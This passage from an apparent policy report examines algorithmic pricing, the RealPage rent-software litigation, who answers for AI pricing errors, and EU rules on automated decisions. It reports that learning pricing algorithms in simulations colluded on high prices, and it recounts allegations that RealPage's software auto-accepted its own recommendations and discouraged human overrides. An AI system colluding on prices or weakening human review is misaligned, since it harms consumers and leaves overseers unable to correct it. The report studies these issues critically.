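*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened when German petrol stations began to use pricing software. Public records showed every station's prices but not which stations had the software. The researchers inferred this from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, around the time the software became widely available.

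Stations that buy software may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for new technology, and that decision should depend little on conditions at any one station.

Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, put the resulting rise in margins at about 15% in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The published study found a rise only at stations that had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted algorithmic pricing, and the increase was almost 40%, according to Clark and Ershov. An earlier draft by Assad gave lower figures, 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets. The margin is only a small part of the price of petrol, so if a station makes 8 cents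 on a litre that sells for €1.40, a 40% higher margin adds about 3 cents.

Where every station had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but not more likely to follow a price rise. A station that knows its rivals will match any cut at once has little to gain from cutting. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the petrol brands or software firms. They could not tell whether competing stations used the same software.

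These results fit the two-shop game poorly. In the game, both shops lose when both automate, but the German stations' margins rose at drivers' expense when all of them automated. Margins did not rise where only some stations adopted the software, although margins alone don't show whether customers switched between stations. The study did not measure human review. Clark and Ershov report only that the software's developers say a large majority of adopters let it run without human intervention.

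### Recommendations and delegation in the laboratory

Researchers have also let pricing algorithms compete in simulations, with no people involved. In several of the experiments that Clark and Ershov cite, learning algorithms came to coordinate on high prices and punish any algorithm that undercut them. Other algorithms or combinations of algorithms increased competition, so it is unclear from the theory which effect firms will see.

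*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, by the economists Normann, Rulié, Stypa and Werner, describes an experiment in which participants played competing firms over repeated rounds. One group set their own prices, a second could hand pricing over to a self-learning algorithm at the start of each game, and a third received the algorithm's recommendations and could override them. Although the algorithm was of a kind that tends towards high prices, prices were lower in both groups with access to it than in the group without it. Participants relied on the algorithm more when they could override it.

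The experiment suggests that human involvement can disrupt coordination among algorithms, and that an override button can encourage people to delegate, perhaps because they feel they can step in later. Laboratory participants have less at stake and less time to learn than a petrol chain, so the experiment is not enough reason to dismiss the German result.

### How RealPage's software set rents

The case of RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, shows most clearly how a supplier can weaken review at many competing firms at once. The US government and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case in January 2025. Their amended complaint, reprinted in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), describes the software in detail, though its claims are one side's allegations.

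Landlords used RealPage's two main programs, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, for about 3 million apartments. The programs also drew on confidential data from other RealPage products, which covered more than 16 million. Every night AI Revenue Management, the newer program, forecast each property's vacancies and applications. It used the private lease records of competing buildings to help estimate how many tenants the landlord would lose at a higher rent. By morning it recommended a rent for each floor plan, such as a one-bedroom apartment. Once the manager had settled that rent, the program priced each apartment based on features such as the view and the lease's end date.

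The software's guardrails limited rent cuts more than rent increases. It never recommended a rent below roughly the lowest charged by comparable buildings, but it could recommend one above the highest. Suppose three nearby buildings charge $1,800, $1,900 and $2,000, and a fourth could fill its empty apartments only at $1,700. The software would still recommend at least $1,800 to the fourth, and if the cheapest building raised its rent to $1,850, that minimum would rise too. When the software predicted that a landlord would miss its occupancy target, it lowered the target and calculated the rent that would earn the most from fewer tenants. Once a floor plan reached its target, the software recommended the highest rent charged by competitors.

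The government alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share private data and to align their prices through RealPage's software. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software. RealPage estimated its own share of that market at 80% or more.

### Why accepting took less effort than overriding

A property manager could accept many of RealPage's recommendations at once but had to reject them one at a time. She had to give a business reason for each rejection, and it had to be something the model could not have taken into account, such as building work. A RealPage pricing adviser then read the reason, and if he disagreed, he took the matter to her regional manager. This process challenged the manager's objections, whereas bank regulators want someone independent to challenge the model.

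The software could also accept its own recommendations. By default, it did so for changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week, although landlords could alter these limits or turn the feature off. A rent of $2,000 could therefore rise to $2,160 within a week without anyone's approval. RealPage trained its advisers to suggest that landlords who did not want automatic acceptance turn it on with a limit of 0%. The feature then accepted no changes, but the adviser would later only have to argue for a higher limit, not for the feature itself. An internal training document described the eventual aim as "accept all recommendations".

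A company can have good reasons to discourage overrides. Zalando profited in one trial from blocking some of them, and a landlord might likewise want to restrain a manager who cuts rents whenever she sees an empty apartment. But the government alleged that RealPage discouraged overrides at many competing landlords while basing its recommendations on their private data. Cutting rents to fill a building may cost a landlord money, but it is also how competition lowers rents for tenants.

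RealPage asked the court to dismiss the case. It has said publicly that the software is lawful, that it recommends lower rents as well as higher ones, and that landlords are free to refuse its recommendations. The government's figures give this defence some support. Between January 2017 and June 2023, landlords accepted only 40–50% of recommendations for new leases, if a final rent within 1% of the recommendation counts as acceptance.

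The government replied that this measure was too narrow, because more than 85% of final rents were within 5% of the recommendation. That is weaker evidence of influence than it sounds, because a manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent would often be within 5% too, which is $100 on a $2,000 apartment. The government had a better argument about the prices of individual apartments. If a landlord used a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, the software adjusted these prices using competitors' expected vacancies, even after a manager had overridden the rent for the floor plan.

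In one piece of marketing, RealPage quoted a landlord who was alarmed to think how far behind their company would be without YieldStar, knowing that others were using it. This fits the competitive argument, but it is evidence of pressure to adopt the software, not of pressure to stop checking it. According to the government, most of the pressure to accept recommendations came from RealPage.

### The settlement and the position in late 2026

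RealPage and the federal government proposed a settlement in November 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out its terms. With limited exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' private data to calculate rents. It may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. It must stop surveying landlords for private information and not discuss pricing strategies with them at its meetings.

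RealPage also may not prevent a landlord from overriding a recommendation or make it harder to do so. Each landlord must set its own limits for accepting recommendations automatically, and any guardrail must restrict increases and decreases equally. According to Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*, the software may no longer lower a landlord's occupancy target to justify a higher rent. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can extend that period by up to 18 months.

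The settlement includes no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ settles RealPage case* (2025). Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, defended it by saying it was as good as any relief the government would get, Reuters reported in *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025). RealPage agreed to follow the terms while the court considered them.

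The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, asked how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules (AAI's *Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026)). The question matters because software can align prices even without private data. If ten landlords use the same formula, it may respond to a fall in demand identically for all of them, even if it uses only public rents. Brown and MacKay's models likewise require only prices that a rival can observe. The right to override helps prevent this alignment only if landlords use it.

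Renters brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large landlords from late 2022. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). According to the official settlement website, the companies that settled deny all the allegations, and the court did not decide who was right (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). A legal expert quoted in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) did not expect the agreement to end the dispute over algorithmic pricing.

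The authorities also pursued individual landlords. The federal government filed a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge in July 2026 (Justice Department, *Competitive Impact Statement*, 2026). In September the District of Columbia settled with two other landlords for $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

California and New York both adopted laws on shared pricing algorithms in October 2025. California's law covers every industry. It forbids firms to use a shared algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce anyone into adopting a price that such an algorithm recommends. The ban on coercion protects a manager's freedom to override the algorithm. New York's law covers rented housing and forbids landlords to set rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses data from several landlords. It depends on how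 the software works, so it applies even when a landlord is free to refuse the software's advice.

### When the market rewards review

Other pressures can give firms a reason to keep human review. A firm that bears the full cost of its mistakes has reason to prevent them, as the losses at Knight Capital and Zillow Offers show. But preventing such losses doesn't necessarily require people to review individual decisions, since Knight needed an automatic limit rather than a person checking each trade.

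Customers may pay for a human check if they can see its value. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, gives the example of people who prefer a human tax preparer in case they are audited. He adds that a firm could let software prepare the return and have a person handle only the audit. A business customer could require review in its contract. An ordinary shopper cannot tell a reviewed price from an unreviewed one, so she cannot reward a shop for checking.

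Insurers can make a firm take account of losses it would otherwise ignore. Suppose review costs $40,000 a year and removes a 1-in-200 annual chance of a $10 million mistake, so it is worth $50,000 a year. A firm with only $2 million to lose would value review at $10,000 and drop it. If the firm has to carry insurance for the full $10 million, and the insurer charges $50,000 a year more without review, the firm saves money by keeping it. This works only if the insurer can tell whether anyone is really checking.

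Liability deters automation in the two-shop game because the cost of 3 is certain. If injured customers recover their losses only half the time, the expected cost falls to 1.5, less than the 2 that a shop gains by automating, and both shops automate again. A claim that takes years to reach court may also have little effect on a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit.

### Is the erosion of oversight only a matter of time?

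Fagan, a law professor, writes that "the erosion of oversight is just a matter of time". He reasons that the economic system rewards people who build machines that outperform humans. Once a machine is better than any human checker, company directors could meet their duties by making sure it stays better. He thinks other kinds of checking will become as redundant as an accountant checking a pocket calculator's sums by hand.

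Fagan expects firms to drop review once it adds nothing, which would be sensible even for a firm without rivals. In the two-shop game, however, competition leads firms to drop review even though review still prevents more losses than it costs. Evidence that models are improving supports Fagan's prediction but does not show that firms are in the game's dilemma.

The calculator is also a poor comparison for many business decisions. Anyone can verify a sum, but a shop needs a trial to find out whether it chose the best price. Fagan suggests that directors might need to do little more than make sure the software is up to date, but that check would not show that it still makes better decisions than a person. A system may maximise profit better than any manager, but at the expense of customers, as in the committed rule for coats.

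Fagan qualifies his claim. He thinks human oversight will remain essential wherever people are at least competitive with machines, including at monitoring, and he notes that no corporation has yet eliminated managerial discretion, because some changes cannot be foreseen. The qualified claim is plausible for narrow, stable tasks that a firm can test cheaply. Without the qualifications, the claim gives no date by which it should come true, so a firm's continued review of its model's decisions in ten years would not be evidence against it.

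Very little of the evidence here directly tests whether competition reduces review. Brown and MacKay's work explains why a firm might profit from faster pricing but does not measure how much firms check. Assad and colleagues observed prices, not the people who might have approved them, and in the RealPage case most of the pressure came from the supplier. A direct test would need firms' records of who approved each decision. A petrol chain, for example, could count how many prices its managers checked at each station before and after a nearby rival adopted pricing software, and compare the change with that at stations without such a rival. If competition erodes review, checks should fall faster at the stations facing an automated rival. If they fall equally everywhere, better software or lower costs is the likelier explanation.

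## Who answers for the outcome inside the firm

A marketing employee at an American consumer electronics company used AI to set and post product prices. A mistake in the instructions put one of the company's main devices on sale at an 85% discount for three hours. By the time anyone corrected the price, over 700 people had placed orders, and the aftermath kept customer-service staff busy for weeks. Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* attributes the story to Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, who told it to Bloomberg. The electronics company remains anonymous, and Teramind has an interest in such stories because it sells software for monitoring employees.

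A slip like this can do so much damage only if other people have let a single instruction change a public price without a limit. They therefore share responsibility with the employee who wrote the instructions, even if that employee is the obvious person to blame.

### Tracing one wrong price

The employee is the only person in Walter's story, so the rest of the chain here is invented. The device has a list price of $1,000 and costs the firm $600. The employee wants to offer "15% off the list price" but types "15% of the list price", and the AI agent sets the price at $150. A manager with ten minutes to look through a batch of 400 price changes approves it. If the firm honours 700 orders for one device each, it loses $450 per device, or $315,000 in total.

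| Person | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Executive who set the objective | That matching rivals' offers within the hour leaves little time for checks | The deadline and the budget for safeguards |
| Owner of the pricing system | That the system had no limit on discounts | The limits, the alarms and whether the system runs at all |
| Developer | That the software sends any price it receives to the website | The code, for example to block prices below cost |
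| Validator | What the system does with an absurd instruction | The launch date, if the firm lets validators delay it |
| Vendor of the AI agent | That users at other firms make similar slips | The default settings, such as asking the user to confirm a large change |
| Marketing employee | The discount she intended | The wording |
| Approving manager | The price, if she noticed it among 400 | That one price, by rejecting it |

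The employee and the manager were the only people who could have spotted the slip that day, but they had the least power to prevent the next one. The system's owner could have set a 30% limit on discounts without knowing anything about this device. The price would then have stopped at $700, still $100 above cost. An alarm that ended the sale after ten minutes would have cut orders to about 40, assuming a steady rate. If the executive had refused to delay the launch by two weeks so that the owner could add these safeguards, she would share responsibility for their absence.

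The firm can't divide the $315,000 according to how much each person could have prevented. The limit would have prevented all of it, and so would a manager who noticed the price, so those two shares alone add up to 200%. The firm can say who failed only if it decided beforehand what each person's job was.

### Whom managers blame

Many firms do not seem to have decided who answers for the outcome. *The Adaptive Advantage*, published on 13 October 2026 by Wharton's centre for human-AI research and the market research firm GBK Collective, surveyed 1,416 people at large American firms. It is the fourth study in an annual series and the first to compare leaders' views with those of entry- and mid-level employees (Knowledge at Wharton, *2026 AI Adoption Report*, 2026). According to the study's press release, 67% used agents to complete tasks or run workflows, but only 17% let agents act autonomously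 (Business Wire, *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth*, 2026).

Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that 48% of managers let AI do the work but required approval first. Another 35% used it for suggestions or drafts and left the final decision to a person. The other 17% allowed AI to act autonomously, with monitoring or sample checks. It is unclear whether these percentages cover all the managers or only those whose firms use agents. If they cover only users, the autonomous share of all firms is nearer 11%. Either way, about five in six of the managers counted have a person make or approve the decision, so there is usually a named person on record when something goes wrong.

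The researchers also asked who should answer for a serious mistake by an agent. Entrepreneur reports that about a quarter of respondents chose the employee using the agent, about a quarter her manager, and about a quarter the firm's risk team. Roughly one in ten chose the vendor, and about as many did not know. The executive who decided to use the agent does not appear among the main answers. Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, told Bloomberg that when he asked senior leaders the same question, they had usually never thought about it.

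The even split is weaker evidence of confusion than it looks. If a quarter of firms always held the employee responsible, a quarter the manager and a quarter the risk team, a survey would produce the same figures even if everyone knew their own firm's rule. Disagreement within a firm is a problem, because the employee may expect her manager to check the price while the manager expects the risk team to have set a limit. To find out how common this is, researchers would need to ask several people at each firm. Korst's conversations suggest that many firms have no rule, but he did not report how many leaders he asked.

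The software company Asana asked workers a similar question. Startups Magazine reported that 20% blamed the end user, 18% the IT team and 9% the agent's creator, while 39% said that nobody was responsible or that they didn't know. This is much more uncertainty than in the Wharton study. The gap may arise partly because Asana's figure combines "nobody" with "don't know", and partly because Asana asked workers instead of leaders. Only 9% of organisations in Asana's survey reviewed the agents that employees had created. In the rest, an employee like the one in marketing could have built a pricing agent without anyone else checking it. Asana has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells software for managing such work.

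### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest an automated system takes the blame for a failure they could do little to prevent. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

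The manager who approved the $150 price had ten minutes to review 400 changes, or 1.5 seconds for each. The firm's records show that she approved the price, so investigators can easily look no further than her. This is unfair to her and leaves the firm exposed, because the system still has no limit on discounts and her successor will have the same 1.5 seconds for each change.

Someone blamed for an error is not in a moral crumple zone if they had a fair chance to stop it. If the screen had shown the 85% discount in red and asked the manager to confirm it, she would have had that chance. The firm can test how fair it was by planting similar errors in other managers' batches. If nine in ten of those managers approve them too, the firm would mostly be punishing her for being on duty when the error came through.

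A person can also lack information she needs without anyone hiding it. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this "qualification attrition", the loss of caveats as analysis passes from one person or system to the next. For example, an analyst writes that, based on two weeks of data, a price cut should raise sales by 20% unless a rival responds. An AI system summarises this as a likely rise of 20%. A manager puts "+20%" on a slide, and an executive approves the cut. Each step seems reasonable, but the executive has committed the firm without knowing that the forecast depends on no rival responding.

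Hill points out that a long report can bury important caveats that a short summary might keep, so sending executives more pages is not a remedy. His theory, which he has not tested by measuring how often caveats disappear, suggests that senior people can end up answering for something they could not see. But an executive, unlike the manager with 400 prices, can insist on seeing the caveats before she signs.

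Some workers also have to defend decisions they did not make. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes an interview study of 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, in which AI systems acted as "arbiters" and the workers had to explain and justify the results. The study can show that this happens, but its sample is too small to estimate how often.

The same article reports that in a September 2026 survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, 72% of a panel of AI experts agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision-makers. Panel member Amit Shah, who runs the software company Instalily.ai, said that calling an agent autonomous enables "blame laundering with better vocabulary". SmarterArticles adds that naming a human owner could also launder blame by moving it from the company to an employee who did not design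 the system and has little power to stop it.

### Feeling responsible and getting the blame

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people still feel responsible for a result when a system leaves them almost no choice. The study recruited 274 people online, and each oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten short videos. In each video the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. The researchers randomly gave participants six, four, two or one action to choose from. In the last video every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

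Participants with only one action felt less responsible than the others, and felt they had understood less and contributed less to the crash. Having two actions instead of six made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. Only the participants with a single action made more accurate decisions, so restricting people's actions improved safety only when it left them no choice.

All the groups rated the developer about equally responsible, so the people with one action did not simply shift the responsibility to the developer. The results for the AI are less clear. The paper's abstract reports no change in how responsible participants considered the AI, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six.

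A manager who can only approve or reject a model's price usually has a workable alternative, which is to keep yesterday's price. The participants with one action had no such alternative. They could reject the action, but that would not have saved the drone, and people rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions. The experiment is therefore a better guide to decisions that can't wait, such as whom to send home when a warehouse conveyor breaks down.

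Faas and colleagues warn that designers might offer "pseudo-choices" to keep people feeling responsible. A firm could ask a manager to pick between two prices without giving her any way to judge which is better. She might then accept blame for a mistake more readily, although she would have no more control over the outcome.

The participants had little experience of such work and nothing at stake, and the researchers did not ask how responsible the drone's operator was. They also measured how responsible people felt, not how much others would blame them. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues, in which some managers accepted less accountability when the AI was called an employee, has the same limit. Neither experiment shows whether a manager's boss will blame her more for a mistake made with an AI than for one made with a colleague, which is what matters for her career.

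A firm could test whether its senior managers assign blame differently when a recommendation comes from a model rather than a colleague. It would give each of them an account of a manager who set a bad price, randomly varying the source of the recommendation and whether the manager followed it. Each senior manager would then say how much to cut that manager's bonus. The answers would also show how heavily the firm penalises an override that goes wrong compared with following a recommendation that goes wrong.

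### Why a manager who disagrees still follows the model

Suppose a manager has examined a price and thinks the model has got it wrong. Her overrides in such cases are right 60% of the time. Each gains the firm $1,000 if it is right and loses $1,000 if it is wrong, so the firm's expected gain from an override is:

0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $1,000 = $200

Her boss gives her one point of credit for an override that works and three points of blame for one that fails. If she follows the model, she gets neither credit nor blame. Her expected score from an override is:

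0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

She therefore follows the model, and over 100 such cases the firm misses out on $20,000. This differs from weak review. The manager has done the check and reached a useful conclusion, so paying her for checks or giving her more time would not help.

Whether she overrides depends on how the firm treats three outcomes. She does so if her chance of being right is greater than:

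b ÷ (c + b + d)

Here c is the credit for a correct override, b is the blame for a wrong one, and d is the blame for following a recommendation she should have overridden. Since the firm would gain as much from a correct override as it would lose from a wrong one, it wants her to override whenever her chance of being right is above 50%.

| Credit for a correct override | Blame for a wrong override | Blame for following a wrong recommendation | She overrides when her chance of being right is above |
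|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 50% |

Under the boss's original scoring, the firm misses out on every override with a 50% to 75% chance of being right. Too much credit encourages bad overrides. If the manager gains three points for a success and loses one for a failure, she will make an override with only a 30% chance of being right, which costs the firm $400 on average. The scoring in the last row gives no credit, but it works because the manager gets the same blame for both kinds of mistake.

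It is hard to blame a manager equally for wrongly overriding the model and for wrongly following it, because the first mistake is easier to see. If sales disappoint after an override, the record shows that the manager chose the price, but if she follows a bad recommendation, the firm may never find out that another price would have done better, and anyone who does notice will probably blame the model. A firm that blocks a random sample of overrides, as Zalando did, can estimate how much overrides gain or lose on average, and so how much it costs when managers hold back from making them.

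Judging overrides one at a time adds to the problem. A manager who is right 60% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting no more than half of her first ten overrides right, and so looking no better than a coin toss. Over 100 overrides, that chance falls to about 3%. If her boss reviews her overall record once a year instead of asking about each failure, she has less reason to avoid a good bet that might go wrong.

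The weights of one and three are only illustrative. In some firms the blame for a failed override may be far heavier, for instance if a manager can lose a promotion over one. In others, managers may get credit for showing independence.

### Bringing authority, information and consequences together

A person can reasonably answer for a decision if she had the authority to change it and the information to see that it needed changing. If she also bears some of the consequences, she has a reason to use both. Firms have several ways of assigning responsibility, but none automatically gives one person all three.

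| Arrangement | Authority | Information | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | With the owner, if she can change or stop the system | With the owner, if someone monitors the system | Fall on the owner, even for other people's mistakes |
| Shared lines of responsibility | Each person has it over one part | Good within each part, poor between them | Easy to dispute |
| Pay tied to outcomes | Unchanged | Unchanged | Spread over everyone in the scheme |
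| Logged reasons | Unchanged | Better, but mostly after the event | Unchanged |

The most common advice is to name an owner. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* reports that researchers want each agent to have a named human manager. Harvard Business Review has proposed a new job, the "agent manager", to supervise agents much as managers supervise people, according to PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight*. An owner gives everyone in the firm someone to call. But if she has no budget for safeguards and can't switch the agent off, the firm has only decided in advance who will take the blame when it fails.

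ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)* includes a stricter version of the advice, in which the owner must have the authority to change or suspend the workflow. Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, told ITPro that accountability "follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". On this view, the owner of the pricing system answers for the missing limit on discounts, and the manager answers only for the exceptions she could really judge. The executives quoted all work for companies with an interest in firms adopting AI, but this principle places more responsibility on the people who deploy an agent than on those who review its output.

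Many organisations would struggle to give an owner that much control. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders. Of these, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. But only 65% said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access, and 52% said they had live monitoring for most or all of their agents. In about a third of the organisations, an owner who saw the $150 price might have been unable to stop the agent at once.

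In a survey sponsored by EY, which advises companies on AI, just 6% of organisations could monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all of their AI agents. Among organisations where an agent had taken an incorrect action, 77% of those with this ability had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the rest. EY acknowledges that this is only a correlation. Better-run organisations may have both better controls and fewer serious errors. The survey covered control of agents, not who owns them.

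Some firms make a senior executive responsible for AI. In the Wharton study, organisations with a chief AI officer were more likely to report strong returns on AI than those that gave the job to an existing executive (58% against 24%). The appointment may not have caused the returns, since a company already doing well with AI has more reason to create the post. Reported returns also don't measure whether anyone answers for mistakes. A chief AI officer has more authority over budgets and deadlines than the person responsible for a single pricing system, but knows less about any particular price.

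Dividing responsibility lets each person answer for what she knows best. The executive can answer for the objective, the owner for the limits and the manager for the exceptions she examines. It is harder to say who answers for something that two people each left to the other, such as a discount limit that the developer expected the owner to request and the owner assumed was already in the code.

Several layers of checking can also weaken each person's reason to be careful. Suppose the code, the validator's tests and the manager's review each independently catch 90% of pricing errors, so only one error in 1,000 gets past all three. If the manager stops checking, one in 100 gets through, and she may not notice the increase for a long time. If everyone responsible for a layer stops checking because they rely on the others, every error gets through. Shared responsibility therefore works better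 if the firm measures each layer separately and makes one person responsible for the gaps between them.

Tying the manager's pay to outcomes could correct her incentive to follow the model. If she receives 1% of the profit from her products, a correct override earns her $10 and a wrong one costs her $10. At a 60% success rate, she gains an average of $2 per override, so overriding benefits both her and the firm. But her 100 overrides a year would earn her only $200, or $10 if she had to share it equally with a team of 20, and fear of a reprimand could easily outweigh that.

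Paying a manager a bonus doesn't help her work out which decision is right. Zara paid its managers more when revenue rose, and they still marked down stock that its system would have kept at a higher price. When results take months to appear, as they did with Zillow's houses, the firm may pay the bonus before it discovers the loss, unless it holds part of the money back.

There is little evidence on pay from firms that use AI. According to The Tribune's *Operating models emerge as primary competitive edge in AI era*, McKinsey surveyed more than 700 executives and senior leaders and found that companies it calls "reinventors" rewarded both team results and individual contributions. These companies reported better performance than others, but the survey can't separate the effect of pay from that of their other changes, and it was not about responsibility for errors.

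Logs help the firm find out what happened. This can be difficult with an agent, because it may pass parts of a task to thousands of other agents, and no person can then easily reconstruct the chain of decisions, as Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says in Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*. A useful log for the $150 price would contain the employee's exact instruction, the version of the agent, the limits in force, what the manager saw on her screen and how much time she had. An investigator who reads that she had 1.5 seconds per price is less likely to conclude that she was careless.

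Written reasons can also preserve the caveats that Hill worries about, if the firm attaches them to the recommendation and the executive must read them before approving it. But people who expect the log to be used against them may write reasons that protect them instead of the ones they acted on. A manager who follows the model can safely write "in line with the recommendation", while one who overrides it has to record a disputable judgement. Logging reasons without changing how the firm treats failed overrides could therefore make managers more reluctant to override.

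It is often easier to let the person who notices a problem act on it than to pass the information up to someone with authority. The firm could let any employee who sees a suspicious price take the product off sale for ten minutes while the owner checks the price. At the normal price of $1,000, each sale missed during a false alarm would cost the firm $400 in profit, though some of those customers would come back. During the three-hour mistake, every ten minutes the device stayed on sale at $150 cost about $17,500. The firm could therefore afford many false alarms for each real one, provided it did not blame employees for raising them.

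Before an agent goes live, the firm can also describe an imagined mistake to everyone in the chain and ask each person separately what they would have seen, what they could have stopped and what would happen to them afterwards. If the manager says the owner is responsible and the owner says the risk team is, the firm can settle who answers for the mistake before any customer has placed an order.

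## What the law requires of the firm and its human reviewers

A firm can largely decide which employee is responsible when a model sets a bad price. It has less freedom when a model's decision could cause someone to lose a job or income, or be refused a loan, because the law may then require a person to take part in the decision. That duty usually falls on the firm, not on the reviewer it appoints. Regulators and courts have to decide how much a reviewer must do to count as having taken part.

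### When a decision is "solely" automated

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Article 22, quoted in Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Verfassungsblog (2023), a law blog, lists three conditions: the decision is about an individual, software alone makes it, and its effects are serious. An ordinary change to the price of a boot doesn't meet the first condition because it isn't a decision about an individual. Dismissing a warehouse worker meets the first and third, so whether Article 22 applies depends on the manager's part in the decision.

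A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law allows it, or if she has explicitly consented. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that the firm must protect her interests even then. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let her contest the decision with a human being.

In draft guidance in March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority argued that a human reviewer needs real authority to overrule the software and must use it when the case calls for it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. If any human involvement took a decision outside Article 22, a firm could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve". A manager who spent 1.5 seconds on each of 400 dismissals would probably not meet the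 authority's standard, even if she had a reject button on her screen.

### When a score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), extended Article 22 to some scores. A bank had refused the claimant, OQ, a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had reached that score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

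The court ruled that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly", in the wording given by the law firm Michalsons. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, OQ might have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty under Article 22 to explain the score and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

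Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies whether or not a person invokes it. A firm therefore can't wait for a complaint before checking whether its process is lawful.

The SCHUFA ruling matters for any firm that buys scores or rankings. The court ruled only on credit scores, but its reasoning could apply to hiring too. If a recruiter reads only the applications that software ranks highest, the ranking could count as the decision on all the other applicants.

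The court did not say how much reliance "strongly" requires. Suppose a bank's staff refuse 96 of 100 applicants with poor scores. If other staff, working from the same files without the scores, would refuse 60 of the same 100, the score has changed at least 36 outcomes. If they would refuse 95, the score may have added little to what the files already showed. A bank could run this comparison on a sample of old applications, which would give better evidence of reliance than the refusal rate alone.

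The CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations.

### Uber's automatic suspensions

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over decisions about its drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Suspended drivers could not earn money through Uber.

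Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, written for Reuters, reports that the suspected fraud included taking detours to inflate fares and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. A driver may also take a detour because a road is closed, which a person could find out by asking the driver. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, CNIL, says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in both kinds of decision. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. It says Uber has since stopped the violations.

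Uber disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent removal. It also called the fine disproportionate, because it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it understates how many drivers the systems affected. The Dutch authority has not published a total.

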